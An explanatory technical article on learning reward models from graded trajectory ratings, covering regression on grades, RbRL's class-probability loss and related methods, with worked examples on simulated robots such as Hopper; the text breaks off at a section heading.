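# Learning reward models from graded trajectory ratings in offline settings

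## What is a graded trajectory rating, and what is offline about learning from it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Practitioners have to write the function that computes the reward, and they often find one only by repeated guesswork. Reward learning instead fits this function to human feedback. One kind of feedback is a graded trajectory rating, in which a person, or a program standing in for a person, grades a single recorded stretch of behaviour on a short ordered scale such as "bad", "neutral" and "good".

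### A robot that hops

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward without losing its balance. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked people to rate recorded clips of it. Each clip lasted at most 200 simulation steps and ended sooner if the robot fell. Raters had guidance on what to look for, from worst to best: falling at once, standing briefly and then falling, hopping once, and hopping several times in a row without falling. Raters could choose their own number of grades, but the simplest scale that fits these four descriptions numbers them from 0 to 3.

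The result is a set of clips, each with a single-digit grade. But the robot sets its joint torques at every step, and the algorithm that trains it needs a reward for each step. A grade of 2 doesn't show whether the push-off or the landing was responsible. In *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016) point out that using the grade as the reward for the last step doesn't work either, because two very different trajectories can end in the same state with similar scores. The grade must be treated as a value of the whole clip, and the sum of the step rewards must be consistent with it.

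This is possible because the same function must score every clip. If a strong push from an upright posture appears often in clips graded 2 and 3 and rarely in clips graded 0, a function that gives that posture a high reward will get the totals right more often than one that does not. But a function can also order clips correctly without distinguishing hopping from other behavior. Clips that end in a fall are short, so a function that returns 1 at every step gives a 30-step fall a total of 30 and a 200-step run of hops a total of 200. A robot trained on that function could do just as well by standing still. Only low-graded clips of a robot standing still would expose the error.

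### Notation

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a function $P$ that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution $\rho$ over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward function. Take the reward function away and what remains is a Markov decision process without rewards, written MDP\R. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add the number $n$ of rating classes to it, and Kharyal and colleagues add the rated dataset $D$:

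$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, P, \rho, \gamma, n, D)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T)$ | A trajectory of $T$ steps; a segment or clip is a shorter piece of one |
| $c(\tau)$ | The rating class of $\tau$, from 0 (worst) to $n-1$ (best) |
| $D_k$ | The trajectories in $D$ with rating class $k$ |
| $\hat r_\theta(s, a)$ | The reward model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$ |
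| $\hat G_\theta(\tau)$ | The predicted return of $\tau$ |
| $r$, $G(\tau)$ | The environment reward, which is the benchmark's own hand-written one, and the return it gives |
| $r^*$, $G^*(\tau)$ | The reward implicit in the rater's judgement, which nobody observes, and its return |
| $\pi(a \mid s)$ | The policy: the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ |

The predicted return is the link between steps and grades:

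$$\hat G_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, \hat r_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount makes later steps count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward at step 200 enters the sum at about 14% of its value. Some papers use the undiscounted sum.

The goal is to learn a reward model whose predicted returns agree with the grades, and then a policy that collects as much predicted return as possible. Both depend on the assumption, which Kharyal and colleagues state explicitly, that if $c(\tau_a) < c(\tau_b)$, then $G^*(\tau_a) < G^*(\tau_b)$. This means that the rater has a consistent step-by-step reward in mind, and that a higher grade $c$ always means a higher total $G^*$ of that reward.

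### From recorded clips to a scored policy

The experiments with simulated ratings in the same paper show the whole pipeline.

1. Record trajectories. The experimenters train an agent on the environment reward and store everything it does along the way, with the return of each trajectory.
2. Rate them. A program holds a list of thresholds $b_0, b_1, \ldots$ and assigns class $k$ to any trajectory with $b_k \le G(\tau) < b_{k+1}$. The experimenters then draw the same number of trajectories from each class.
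3. Fit the reward model. An optimiser changes $\theta$ until the predicted returns agree with the grades. The methods differ in what they count as agreement: regression compares the return with the grade as a number, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL, the method of White and colleagues) asks which interval the return falls into, and R4 (the method of Kharyal and colleagues) looks only at the order.
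4. Train a policy. A new agent starts from nothing in the simulator and receives $\hat r_\theta(s_t, a_t)$ at each step where the environment reward would normally be.
5. Score the policy. The experimenters let it act and add up the environment reward.

The reward model never receives the environment reward directly, but the experiments use that reward to generate the data, grade the trajectories and evaluate the final result. This is convenient in an experiment, but the method is meant for situations where no reward function exists. The recordings must then come from another source, such as the logs of a system already in use, which El Asri and colleagues propose to have an expert score afterwards. The final evaluation also has to change. When White and colleagues asked people to teach Hopper a backflip, the environment reward for hopping forward could not measure success, so the researchers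 judged the learned policies by looking at videos.

### Offline feedback and offline reinforcement learning

"Offline" can describe two parts of this pipeline. Feedback is offline when the reward model trains on a fixed dataset of ratings. It is online when the rater keeps rating the agent's newest behaviour and the reward model keeps changing while the policy learns. White and colleagues' user study used online feedback. Participants gave labels for 30 minutes while the reward model and the policy were both learning, and training then continued without the participants to 4 million time-steps.

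In offline reinforcement learning, "offline" refers to how the policy is learned. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) describes the problem as "whether a good policy can be learned from a fixed dataset of past interactions". No new interaction takes place at any stage.

The pipeline above has only the first property. Kharyal and colleagues freeze the rated dataset, but their agent then acts in the simulator for as many episodes as it needs. They chose offline feedback mainly to compare loss functions cleanly, since with a fixed dataset they didn't have to decide how often to ask for ratings or which trajectories to show.

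*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) describes an experiment with both properties. The stored data came from a point-mass robot travelling between random places in a small maze. A person compared pairs of clips from this data and preferred those that looked like part of a counter-clockwise orbit. The researchers fitted a reward to the comparisons and then trained a policy on the same data, with no simulator. The policy learned to orbit the maze, although no stored segment contained a complete orbit. The feedback was pairwise preferences, not grades. *TROFI* (2025), short for Trajectory-Ranked OFfline Inverse reinforcement learning, has the same structure but uses ranked trajectories. It learns a reward from them, labels every step of the dataset with that reward, and trains a policy on the result with TD3+BC, an offline algorithm.

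Training can fail in different ways in the two settings. An agent that can explore a simulator will reach states that no rated clip contains. The reward model has to extrapolate there, and an agent that maximises its predictions will be drawn to states where they are too high. Kharyal and colleagues describe a penalty on high predicted rewards outside the dataset, though they did not use it in their experiments. An agent confined to stored data cannot try actions that the data cover poorly, so its training has to be pessimistic about them.

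Ren and Xie bound the number of trajectories a learner needs in the fully offline case. Suppose a task lasts $H$ steps, each worth between 0 and 1, and each stored trajectory has one numerical label that equals its true return on average. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's return, a learner needs on the order of $H^4 C / \varepsilon^2$ trajectories, up to logarithmic factors. The coverage term $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and action and how often the data do. They also prove that at constant coverage no algorithm can improve on $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, so for a fixed $\varepsilon$, doubling the length of the task multiplies the requirement by sixteen. This is more than a learner needs when it sees the reward at every step. Their hard case has deterministic transitions and only two actions, so the extra trajectories are needed because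 $H$ rewards are combined into one label. A simulator would probably not remove that need, since it supplies transitions but no labels. A grade from 0 to 3 is also a coarser label than the one in the theorem.

Reward models can also be harder to evaluate offline. Shin and colleagues found that on many standard offline datasets, replacing every reward with zero or a constant produced policies that performed about as well as those trained on the true rewards, or better. The policies did well mostly because the stored behaviour was good, so a good policy is weak evidence for a good reward model in those datasets. An agent trained from scratch in a simulator has no stored behaviour to learn from, so its final score depends much more on the reward it was given.

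### What a grade conveys that a preference does not

Reward learning more often uses pairwise preferences, where a person sees two clips and picks the better one. White and colleagues object that this gives the person no way to express "A is better than B, but they're both bad!". Some preference methods allow ties, but a tie between two bad clips looks the same as a tie between two good ones. Preferences alone also don't show how close an algorithm has come to what the user wants.

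A grade carries more information per answer than a comparison. A comparison yields at most one bit, and a grade on a four-point scale yields at most two. The difference grows when grades are combined. If a consistent rater grades 100 clips and puts 25 in each of four classes, the grades determine the order of 3,750 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

Grades don't order the other 1,200 pairs, because both clips in each pair have the same grade. Two Hopper clips graded 3 may show four hops and nine hops, and nothing in the data separates them. White and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't try to distinguish clips of the same class, and they suggest starting with ratings and refining with preferences later. Whether the reward model learns the absolute level of a grade also depends on the loss. Regression on the grade keeps the level, while a loss based only on order preserves the fact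 that two clips are worse than the others but not that both are bad.

### The tasks and the algorithm that trains the policy

Nearly all the later evidence comes from a few simulated bodies. The first four below come from OpenAI Gym and the last two from the DeepMind Control Suite, both collections of standard test environments.

- Reacher: a jointed arm moves its tip to a red target and keeps it there, in episodes of 50 steps.
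- Inverted Double Pendulum: a cart slides back and forth to balance two poles joined end to end.
- HalfCheetah: a flat two-legged runner moves forward as fast as it can.
- Hopper: the one-legged robot of the example, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps that end early if it falls.
- Walker: a flat two-legged body stands or walks.
- Quadruped: a four-legged body walks or runs.

In each of them, an action is a set of continuous quantities, such as joint torques. The algorithm that usually trains the policy is Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018. One neural network, the actor, proposes actions, and others, the critics, estimate how much reward will follow. "Soft" refers to a bonus for keeping the actions somewhat random, which keeps the agent exploring. SAC stores past steps in a buffer and learns from them repeatedly, but it is still online reinforcement learning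 because the agent keeps adding new experience to the buffer. When feedback is online, Kharyal and colleagues recompute every reward in the buffer after each change to the reward model. With offline feedback, the reward model is finished before SAC starts, so the rewards don't need to be recomputed.

### Where the methods came from

Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, credit the basic method to a 2013 paper by El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin on dialogue systems. Both groups worked in inverse reinforcement learning, which normally infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. The new method instead let the expert score recordings of any quality. El Asri and colleagues treated each score as a noisy measurement of the return and fitted a linear reward to it. They tested the method on a spoken system for making appointments,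 starting with 1,734 real dialogues that users had rated from 1 to 10. A model of those ratings scored simulated dialogues, and the policy then learned by interaction over 5,000 dialogues, so the study already combined offline feedback with online policy learning.

Burchfiel and colleagues described the change as turning the expert from a demonstrator into a judge, who need not be able to do the task. They also considered judges who must round their scores to a fixed scale, such as one to five stars, and treated the rounding as another source of error in the scores.

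RbRL (2024) treats grades as classes, no longer as measurements of the return. Its reward model is a neural network, which extended the approach to simulated robots. Two papers from June 2025 build on it. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* gets its ratings from AI models that process images and text. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* brings back regression alongside classification, arguing that classification alone misses the scalar nature of a rating. R4 (2026) instead trains the reward model to reproduce only the order of the classes.

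## Can a rating be fitted as a number by regression?

The oldest method fits the reward model by least squares. The model's predicted rewards for each clip are added up to give a predicted return, and an optimiser adjusts the model to minimise the squared difference between that return and the clip's grade, averaged over all clips.

El Asri and colleagues and Burchfiel and colleagues both did this with a linear reward. They describe each state by a list of numbers, its features $\phi(s)$, and give each feature a weight, so that $\hat r_\theta(s) = \theta^\top \phi(s)$. The predicted return then depends on a trajectory only through its discounted feature totals, $\psi(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^{\,t-1}\phi(s_t)$. With $N$ rated trajectories, the fit is

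$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(c(\tau_i) - \theta^\top \psi(\tau_i)\right)^2$$

This is ordinary linear regression, with one row per trajectory, the feature totals as inputs and the grade as output. Solving it takes one step and requires neither reinforcement learning nor a model of how the environment responds to actions.

### What one grade leaves open

If a clip's grade is treated as the sum of its step rewards, a grade of 8 on a 50-step clip gives one equation with 50 unknowns. A reward of 0.16 at every step satisfies it, and so does a reward of 8 at the last step and 0 everywhere else. Any 49 of the rewards can take any value, as long as the remaining one brings the total to 8. Other clips narrow the choice only if they contain some of the same features in different proportions.

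Suppose a reward model for Hopper has two features. One equals 1 at each step where the robot is upright, and the other equals 1 at each step where it pushes off from the ground. Without discounting, three clips might look like this:

| Clip | Upright steps | Push-offs | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 20 | 2 | 3 |

Clip A gives the equation $10\theta_1 + 2\theta_2 = 2$. Its solutions include the weights (0.2, 0), which give push-offs no reward, and (0, 1), which give upright steps no reward. Clip B has twice the features and twice the grade, so its equation is clip A's multiplied by 2 and doesn't narrow down the weights. Clip C has as many upright steps as B but two fewer push-offs, and its grade is one lower. A push-off must therefore be worth 0.5, which leaves 0.1 for an upright step.

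Burchfiel and colleagues point out that, with $k$ features, a unique solution needs at least $k$ trajectories whose feature totals are linearly independent. When they had fewer, they used LASSO, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets most of them to zero. The penalty gives a single solution, but one chosen for reasons that have little to do with the task. Given clip A alone, it would select (0.2, 0), because upright steps are more frequent than push-offs, so a smaller weight on them produces the same grade.

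Someone who controls the robot could try to record the missing clip, but that requires a policy that produces a chosen set of feature totals. Burchfiel and colleagues proved that finding such a policy is strongly NP-hard in general, so an efficient method that always works is unlikely to exist. With a fixed offline dataset, recording new clips isn't an option anyway. Neural networks have the same ambiguity, though it is harder to see. They tend to assign similar rewards to similar states, and where the data don't determine how to divide a grade among the steps, this tendency does.

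### What the linear methods guarantee

El Asri and colleagues prove that least squares recovers the rater's reward under two main assumptions: the true reward is a linear function of the features, and the errors in the scores average out to zero. With $d$ features, the mean squared error of the step rewards is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{\lambda_M}{\lambda_m}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2 d}{N}$$

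Here $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the scores, and $\lambda_M$ depends on the scale of the features. The important term is $\lambda_m$, which is small when some combination of features barely appears in the trajectory totals. If the dataset held only copies of clips A and B, $\lambda_m$ would be zero and the bound infinite. Otherwise, doubling the number of features requires about twice as many trajectories. For a policy learned from the fitted reward, the bound on squared loss has a further factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

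They checked this on Garnets, small, randomly generated decision problems. Each had 100 states with one feature per state, and a random policy produced trajectories of about 100 steps. The simulated rater added noise to the true return and rounded it to a whole number on a scale from roughly 0 to 10. As the number of trajectories grew from 100 to 1,000, the loss of the resulting policy fell towards zero. The scores also made up for poor behaviour in the data. With 300 trajectories, Projection, a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that imitates the demonstrator and ignores scores, matched the score-based method only when the demonstrator acted optimally in about 60% of states. With 500 trajectories, it needed about 80%.

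Burchfiel and colleagues bound how far the learned policy's return can fall short of the best policy's, without assuming anything about where the trajectories come from. The shortfall is at most $2(\delta + \varepsilon)$, where $\delta$ is the largest error in any score and $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap between a score and the model's prediction for it. Rounding to whole grades can make $\delta$ as large as 0.5, and the bound is then at least one full grade, a third of the range on a scale from 0 to 3.

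The bound also requires the feature totals of both policies to be weighted averages of the totals in the rated data. A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so this condition can hold only if some recorded trajectory is already at least as good as the best policy is on average. For policies outside this range, the possible error grows in proportion to the feature totals. If a policy has three times the feature totals of a rated trajectory, the error in its predicted return may be three times as large.

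The method did better in their experiments than the bound suggests. The task was to cross terrain in a satellite image divided into 1,350 squares, with a true reward of 10 for road, 0 for dirt and -10 for trees. With five terrain features and 30 random trajectories, whose scores were rounded into only five evenly spaced bins, the method found policies worth over 80% of the best one on average. This figure somewhat overstates performance because the researchers shifted all rewards to be non-negative before computing it, so an agent that spent all its time on dirt would already get about half. In another run, with roughly 63,000 image features and LASSO, 30 exact scores still gave over 88%. Those scores could not have determined 63,000 weights, but very different weights can lead to the same policy.

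### Equal steps between grades

Regression with squared error assumes that moving from a grade of 2 to 3 adds as much return as moving from 8 to 9. Many raters probably don't use a scale this way. A rater may save the top grade for rare cases, or give it to everything from good to superb.

Suppose the scale for the three Hopper clips stops at 3, so that clip B gets a 3 instead of a 4. No pair of weights now fits all three grades exactly, and the least-squares solution is 0.14 for an upright step and 0.1 for a push-off. This reduces the value of a push-off from five upright steps to less than one. If each hop risks a fall, a robot would have good reason to hop under the first reward but would mostly stand still under the second. The predicted returns are 1.6 for A, 3.2 for B and 3.0 for C, which still puts the clips in the correct order, so checking the order would not reveal the change in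 the weights.

Both early papers treat the error from coarse grading as rounding error. El Asri and colleagues assume it averages out to zero, and Burchfiel and colleagues assume it is at most half a bin in size. Neither assumption fits a top grade with no upper limit, where the error can be large and always has the same sign. The simulated raters in both papers used evenly spaced steps, so the experiments don't test the rounding assumption.

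The one experiment with human ratings, a dialogue study by El Asri and colleagues, didn't fully rely on treating ratings as evenly spaced numbers. It scored the simulated dialogues with an ordinal logistic regression, which uses the order of the users' ratings and lets the distances between them vary. Compared with a handwritten policy, the learned policy raised the estimated rating from 8.27 to 8.45 and cut the average dialogue from 6.5 turns to 4.8, but a measure of how well the appointment suited both sides fell from 0.88 to 0.79. The model that estimated these ratings had also supplied the training scores, and no users rated the new policy, so people may not notice the small gain.

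In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) train the reward model on the assumption that the rater perceives the return with some noise and reports the grade whose interval contains the perceived value. The cutpoints between intervals need not be evenly spaced, since people typically don't apply uniform thresholds. Kharyal and colleagues go further, with loss functions that use only the order of the grades and not the distances between them.

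### Length and survival

The length shortcut, a constant reward for every step, can order the clips and also fit their numerical grades closely. Suppose four Hopper clips last 20, 60, 140 and 200 steps and have grades of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The best constant reward is 0.0148 per step, which predicts grades of 0.3, 0.9, 2.1 and 3.0 and accounts for about 98% of the variation. A network that has found this constant has very little error left to reduce, so it may learn almost nothing about hopping from further training.

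Clips of equal length remove the shortcut, because a constant reward per step then adds the same amount to every prediction. But they make the numbering of the scale matter. If every clip lasts 50 steps, adding a constant $b$ to every grade keeps the order and spacing of the grades but raises the fitted reward for each step by $b/50$. This doesn't change which policy is best in a task that always runs for a fixed number of steps, but it changes the value of staying up in a task that ends when the robot falls.

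Suppose a robot that shuffles along badly earns a 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, which gives it a reward of about 0.04 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, shuffling forever is worth 4 and falling over is worth 0 from then on, so the robot does better to stay up. Renumbering the same ten grades from -9 to 0 doesn't change the rater's opinion, but the shuffle now earns -8, or -0.16 per step. Shuffling forever is then worth -16, so the robot does better to fall at once. Even behaviour with the top grade only ties with falling.

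An intercept, a free constant in the regression, can absorb the offset of the rating scale, but not reliably when all clips are the same length. With 50-step clips, an intercept of $b$ and a constant reward of $b/50$ per step give identical predictions, so the grades contain no information about how much reward a step of survival should get. Clips of different lengths could supply that information, but they also bring the shortcut back. In practice somebody has to decide how much survival should count, and a designer who uses the numbers printed on the rating scale makes that decision unknowingly.

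### Ratings against five other kinds of feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of regression on ratings with neural networks. It simulated six kinds of feedback on ten tasks. Six tasks used simulated bodies from the MuJoCo physics engine: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper, a four-legged Ant, a Swimmer and a Humanoid. In another, a robot arm swept an object into a hole, and the remaining three were highway-driving tasks. The feedback was offline, but the policies then learned by interacting with the simulator.

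For each task, the researchers trained expert agents on the environment reward and saved copies at 20 points during training. They ran these copies and cut the recordings into segments of 50 steps, or fewer where an episode ended. They made five datasets per task, each with 10,000 segments. A program rated the segments by dividing the range of discounted returns into ten bins of equal width, numbered from 1 to 10. The reward model was a six-layer network trained to minimize the squared difference between a segment's rating and the sum of its predicted step rewards, with no intercept.

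| Feedback | What one label covers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A segment with a grade from 1 to 10 | Squared error on the sum |
| Comparison | Two segments, one with a higher return | Cross-entropy on the preference |
| Demonstration | An expert segment, treated as better than random behaviour | Cross-entropy on the preference |
| Correction | A segment and an expert's better version of it | Cross-entropy on the preference |
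| Description | An averaged state-action pair with its average reward | Squared error on the step |
| Descriptive preference | Two such pairs, one with a higher reward | Cross-entropy on the preference |

Equal-width bins space the grades evenly, apart from rounding, so this is a favourable test for regression. The treatment of length is less favourable. In tasks where a fall ends the episode, some segments are very short, and most of these will have a grade of 1. A five-step segment with a grade of 1 averages 0.2 per step, the same as a 50-step segment with a grade of 10. The steps just before a fall can therefore look as rewarding as the best running.

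With exact feedback, descriptions and descriptive preferences usually did best, though demonstrations did best on Swimmer. Ratings and other feedback types were competitive with comparisons, which many researchers assume are better because people find them easier to give. On three tasks, some of the learned rewards produced policies as good as the experts, but on Swimmer and Ant the policies were clearly worse than those trained on the environment reward.

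Comparing ratings with descriptions nearly tests the step-level ambiguity. Both use squared error and 10,000 labels, but a description labels a single step, so there is no total to divide among steps. Descriptions do better, as expected if summing over 50 steps loses useful information. But the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because descriptions also give an exact average reward, while ratings have only ten levels. Descriptions would also be much harder to collect from people, since each one is an average of many states rather than a clip someone could watch.

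Metz and colleagues also found that rewards learned from ratings correlated highly with the environment reward on the MuJoCo tasks, but the correlation was a poor guide to how well the policies performed. On Ant the correlation was high and the agents still did poorly, while on Humanoid some agents came close to the experts with rewards that correlated less well. Staying upright may explain part of the Humanoid result, because the standard task gives 5 points for every step the robot stays up. A robot that only stood for the full 1,000 steps would collect about 5,000 points, and the experts averaged 5,818. The study doesn't distinguish standing from walking.

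How much these agents gained from survival also depended on the algorithm. The main text says they were trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), another online algorithm, but the appendix lists SAC for Hopper and Humanoid. The PPO agents received rewards with the running mean subtracted, which is a shift of the kind described above, while the SAC agents received them unchanged. A SAC agent on Humanoid with a reward learned from ratings of 1 to 10 would usually earn a positive reward for every step it stayed up. A PPO agent on Walker2d earned about zero for an average step and less than zero for a poor one. The results therefore mix the effect of the feedback with the effect of the reward's offset, and comparing tasks can't separate the two.

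The researchers then added random errors to the feedback. For ratings, a noise level of 0.5 meant a nominal standard deviation of 5 points, but the program kept every rating between 1 and 10, and the researchers roughly estimated that the effect was comparable to ordinary noise with a standard deviation of just over 1 point. As the noise grew, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the environment reward than those learned from descriptions. The policies' performance often fell surprisingly little, though it fell more on Swimmer than on Hopper. One possible reason, based on the theory for linear rewards, is that the error depends on the noise divided by the number of trajectories, so 10,000 ratings can average out much of the noise.

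Few people would rate 10,000 clips for one task. When Metz and colleagues trained on smaller random samples of the same data, performance dropped noticeably with ratings and less with comparisons. The program had set the bins using the full dataset, and the researchers caution that setting new bins for each sample might have changed the result.

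## How does a reward model learn to predict the rating class?

RbRL treats grades as classes, so it doesn't need the partly arbitrary numbers that regression requires for each grade. White and colleagues add up the predicted step rewards, rescale the total to between 0 and 1, and convert it into a probability for each grade. Training then raises the probability of the grade that the rater gave.

### From step rewards to class probabilities

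The calculation has four steps.

1. Compute the predicted return $\hat G_\theta(\tau)$ of each trajectory.
2. Rescale the returns so that the lowest in the rated dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\tilde G(\tau) = \frac{\hat G_\theta(\tau) - \min_{\tau'} \hat G_\theta(\tau')}{\max_{\tau'} \hat G_\theta(\tau') - \min_{\tau'} \hat G_\theta(\tau')}$$

3. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $n$ intervals, one for each class, with boundaries $0 = B_0 \le B_1 \le \ldots \le B_n = 1$.
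4. Compute the probability of each class $i$:

$$Q_i(\tau) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde G - B_i)(\tilde G - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(\tilde G - B_j)(\tilde G - B_{j+1})}}$$

The product $(\tilde G - B_i)(\tilde G - B_{i+1})$ is negative when the return lies between the two boundaries and positive when it lies outside them. Because of the minus sign in front, the class whose interval contains the return gets the highest probability, and the constant $k$ controls how much higher it is.

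The loss is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_\tau \log Q_{c(\tau)}(\tau)$, where $Q_{c(\tau)}(\tau)$ is the predicted probability of trajectory $\tau$'s actual grade. A trajectory adds nothing to the loss if this probability is 1, about 0.7 if it is 0.5, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01.

### Six trajectories worked by hand

White and colleagues recompute the boundaries from the current predictions instead of choosing them in advance. They set the boundaries so that each interval holds as many trajectories as the rater put in that class. A strict rater and a generous one will therefore get different boundaries from the same predicted returns.

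Suppose a rater has graded six trajectories, three as bad, two as neutral and one as good. The table lists them in order of predicted return, and the last column uses $k = 10$.

| Trajectory | Grade | Predicted return | Rescaled | Falls in interval | Probability of its own grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bad | 2 | 0 | bad | 0.97 |
| 2 | neutral | 4 | 0.2 | bad | 0.14 |
| 3 | bad | 5 | 0.3 | bad | 0.71 |
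| 4 | bad | 7 | 0.5 | neutral | 0.27 |
| 5 | neutral | 10 | 0.8 | neutral | 0.63 |
| 6 | good | 12 | 1 | good | 0.64 |

Three trajectories have the grade "bad", so the first boundary goes halfway between the third and fourth lowest returns, at 0.4. Two have the grade "neutral", so the second boundary goes halfway between the fifth and sixth lowest, at 0.9. The intervals now hold the right number of trajectories (three, two and one), but trajectories 2 and 4 are in each other's intervals. These two contribute 72% of the total loss of 4.5, and training will mostly raise the return of trajectory 2 and lower that of trajectory 4. If they swap returns, the boundaries stay at 0.4 and 0.9, and all six trajectories fall in the right intervals.

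The interval for "good" is only 0.1 wide in this example because a single trajectory defines it, which suggests why uneven class sizes cause problems. A grade that the rater never uses has an interval of zero width.

Rescaling makes the loss sensitive to extreme predictions. If the model predicts a return of 102 instead of 12 for trajectory 6, the order of the trajectories is unchanged, but the other five rescaled returns now lie between 0 and 0.08. The odds of "neutral" against "bad" for trajectory 2 rise from 0.17 to 0.90, so the model now gives the two classes nearly equal probabilities for a trajectory it previously placed firmly in the wrong class.

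When all clips have the same length, rescaling also cancels any constant added to every step reward, so the ratings don't determine that constant. It depends instead on the network's initialization and on any penalty on large rewards. The constant affects how much reward an agent gets for surviving longer. With regression, the numbering of the rating scale influenced that amount, but here it doesn't.

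### What the formula amounts to

White and colleagues leave their formula as it stands, but a short derivation relates it to an older statistical model. Multiplying out the exponent gives

$$-k(\tilde G - B_i)(\tilde G - B_{i+1}) = -k\tilde G^2 + k(B_i + B_{i+1})\tilde G - kB_iB_{i+1}$$

The term $-k\tilde G^2$ is the same for every class, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another. For two neighbouring classes, what remains is

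$$\log\frac{Q_{i+1}}{Q_i} = k\,(B_{i+2} - B_i)(\tilde G - B_{i+1})$$

The two classes are equally likely at the boundary between them, and the log-odds change linearly as you move away from it. Statisticians call this an adjacent-category logit model and use it for ordered answers, such as those on a survey scale. The simplest version uses the same slope for every pair of neighbouring classes, but in RbRL the slope grows with the combined width of the two intervals. In the example, the slope is 9 between "bad" and "neutral" and 6 between "neutral" and "good".

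In RbRL a single number, the return, determines all the class probabilities, so with this form the cross-entropy loss grows as the predicted return moves further from the correct class. For example, with five classes numbered 0 to 4, equal intervals and $k = 30$, a trajectory with a grade of 3 contributes a loss of 1.5 if its predicted return is in the middle of class 4, and 5.3 if it is in the middle of class 1. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* argues that cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes, and so penalizes mistaking a 3 for a 1 no more than mistaking it for a 4. This criticism applies to an ordinary classifier with a separate output for each class, but not to RbRL.

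### Where each probability peaks

White and colleagues state that $Q_i$ is highest when the return is halfway between the boundaries of class $i$. The numerator does peak there, but the denominator changes with the return as well. They illustrate the claim with five equal intervals and $k = 30$, and their formula gives these values:

| Rescaled return | $Q_0$ | $Q_1$ | $Q_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
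| 0.1 (middle of class 0) | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 (boundary) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 (middle of class 1) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 (middle of class 2) | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.62 |

The worst class is most likely at 0, and by symmetry the best class is most likely at 1. To see why, write $m_i$ for the midpoint of class $i$ and hold the boundaries fixed. Differentiating the log of the formula gives

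$$\frac{d \log Q_i}{d\tilde G} = 2k\Big(m_i - \sum_j Q_j m_j\Big)$$

The sum is the average of the midpoints, weighted by the current probabilities. It is always higher than the lowest midpoint, so $Q_0$ falls across the whole range. An inner class's probability peaks where the average equals that class's own midpoint. With these settings, $Q_2$ peaks at exactly 0.5 and $Q_1$ at about 0.298. The published claim is therefore nearly right for the three inner classes and wrong for the outer two.

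The error doesn't harm the method. If a superb trajectory has the top grade of 3 and the model predicts 4, regression penalises that prediction. RbRL has no such target for the top class, and a higher return always makes the top grade more likely.

### How much k matters

White and colleagues describe $k$ as a measure of how noisy the rater's labels are. At $k = 0$, every class is equally likely regardless of the return. As $k$ grows, the probabilities approach steps at the class boundaries.

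The right value of $k$ depends on the number of classes, $n$. If the class intervals are equal, a trajectory in the middle of its class has log odds of $k/n^2$ of being rated in that class rather than a given neighbouring one. At $k = 30$, the odds are about 1,800 to 1 with two classes and 2.3 to 1 with six. Comparing different numbers of classes at a fixed $k$ therefore also changes the assumed reliability of the rater.

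Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried five values of $k$ between 0.1 and 10. A simulated rater graded the agent's own behaviour, so the feedback was online. It gave 1,000 ratings for Walker and 2,000 each for Quadruped and Cheetah. They tested each task with two classes and with six, and $k = 1$ had the highest average return in four of the six cases. They recommend a value near 1.

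The differences are often small. On Walker with six classes, the average return was 931 at $k = 1$ and between 912 and 916 at the other four values of $k$. On Quadruped with six classes, it was 478 at $k = 1$ and 474 at $k = 5$, with an error of about 138 in each case.

A value of 1 is also very low if $k$ is read as label noise. With five equal classes, a trajectory in the exact middle of class 2 has a 22% probability of being rated class 2, compared with 20% from guessing. The midpoint claim also becomes less accurate, because $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ both peak at 0, and $Q_3$ and $Q_4$ both peak at 1. The loss therefore raises the returns of the better classes and lowers those of the worse ones, with hardly any target in between.

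That may be enough for training. When $k$ is small, the slope formula reduces to a constant for each class, multiplied by $k$. Adam, the optimiser in the original code, rescales its updates so that multiplying the loss by a constant makes little difference. Setting $k$ to 0.1 or 1 should therefore give similar results, which fits the flat results on Walker.

### A different class probability

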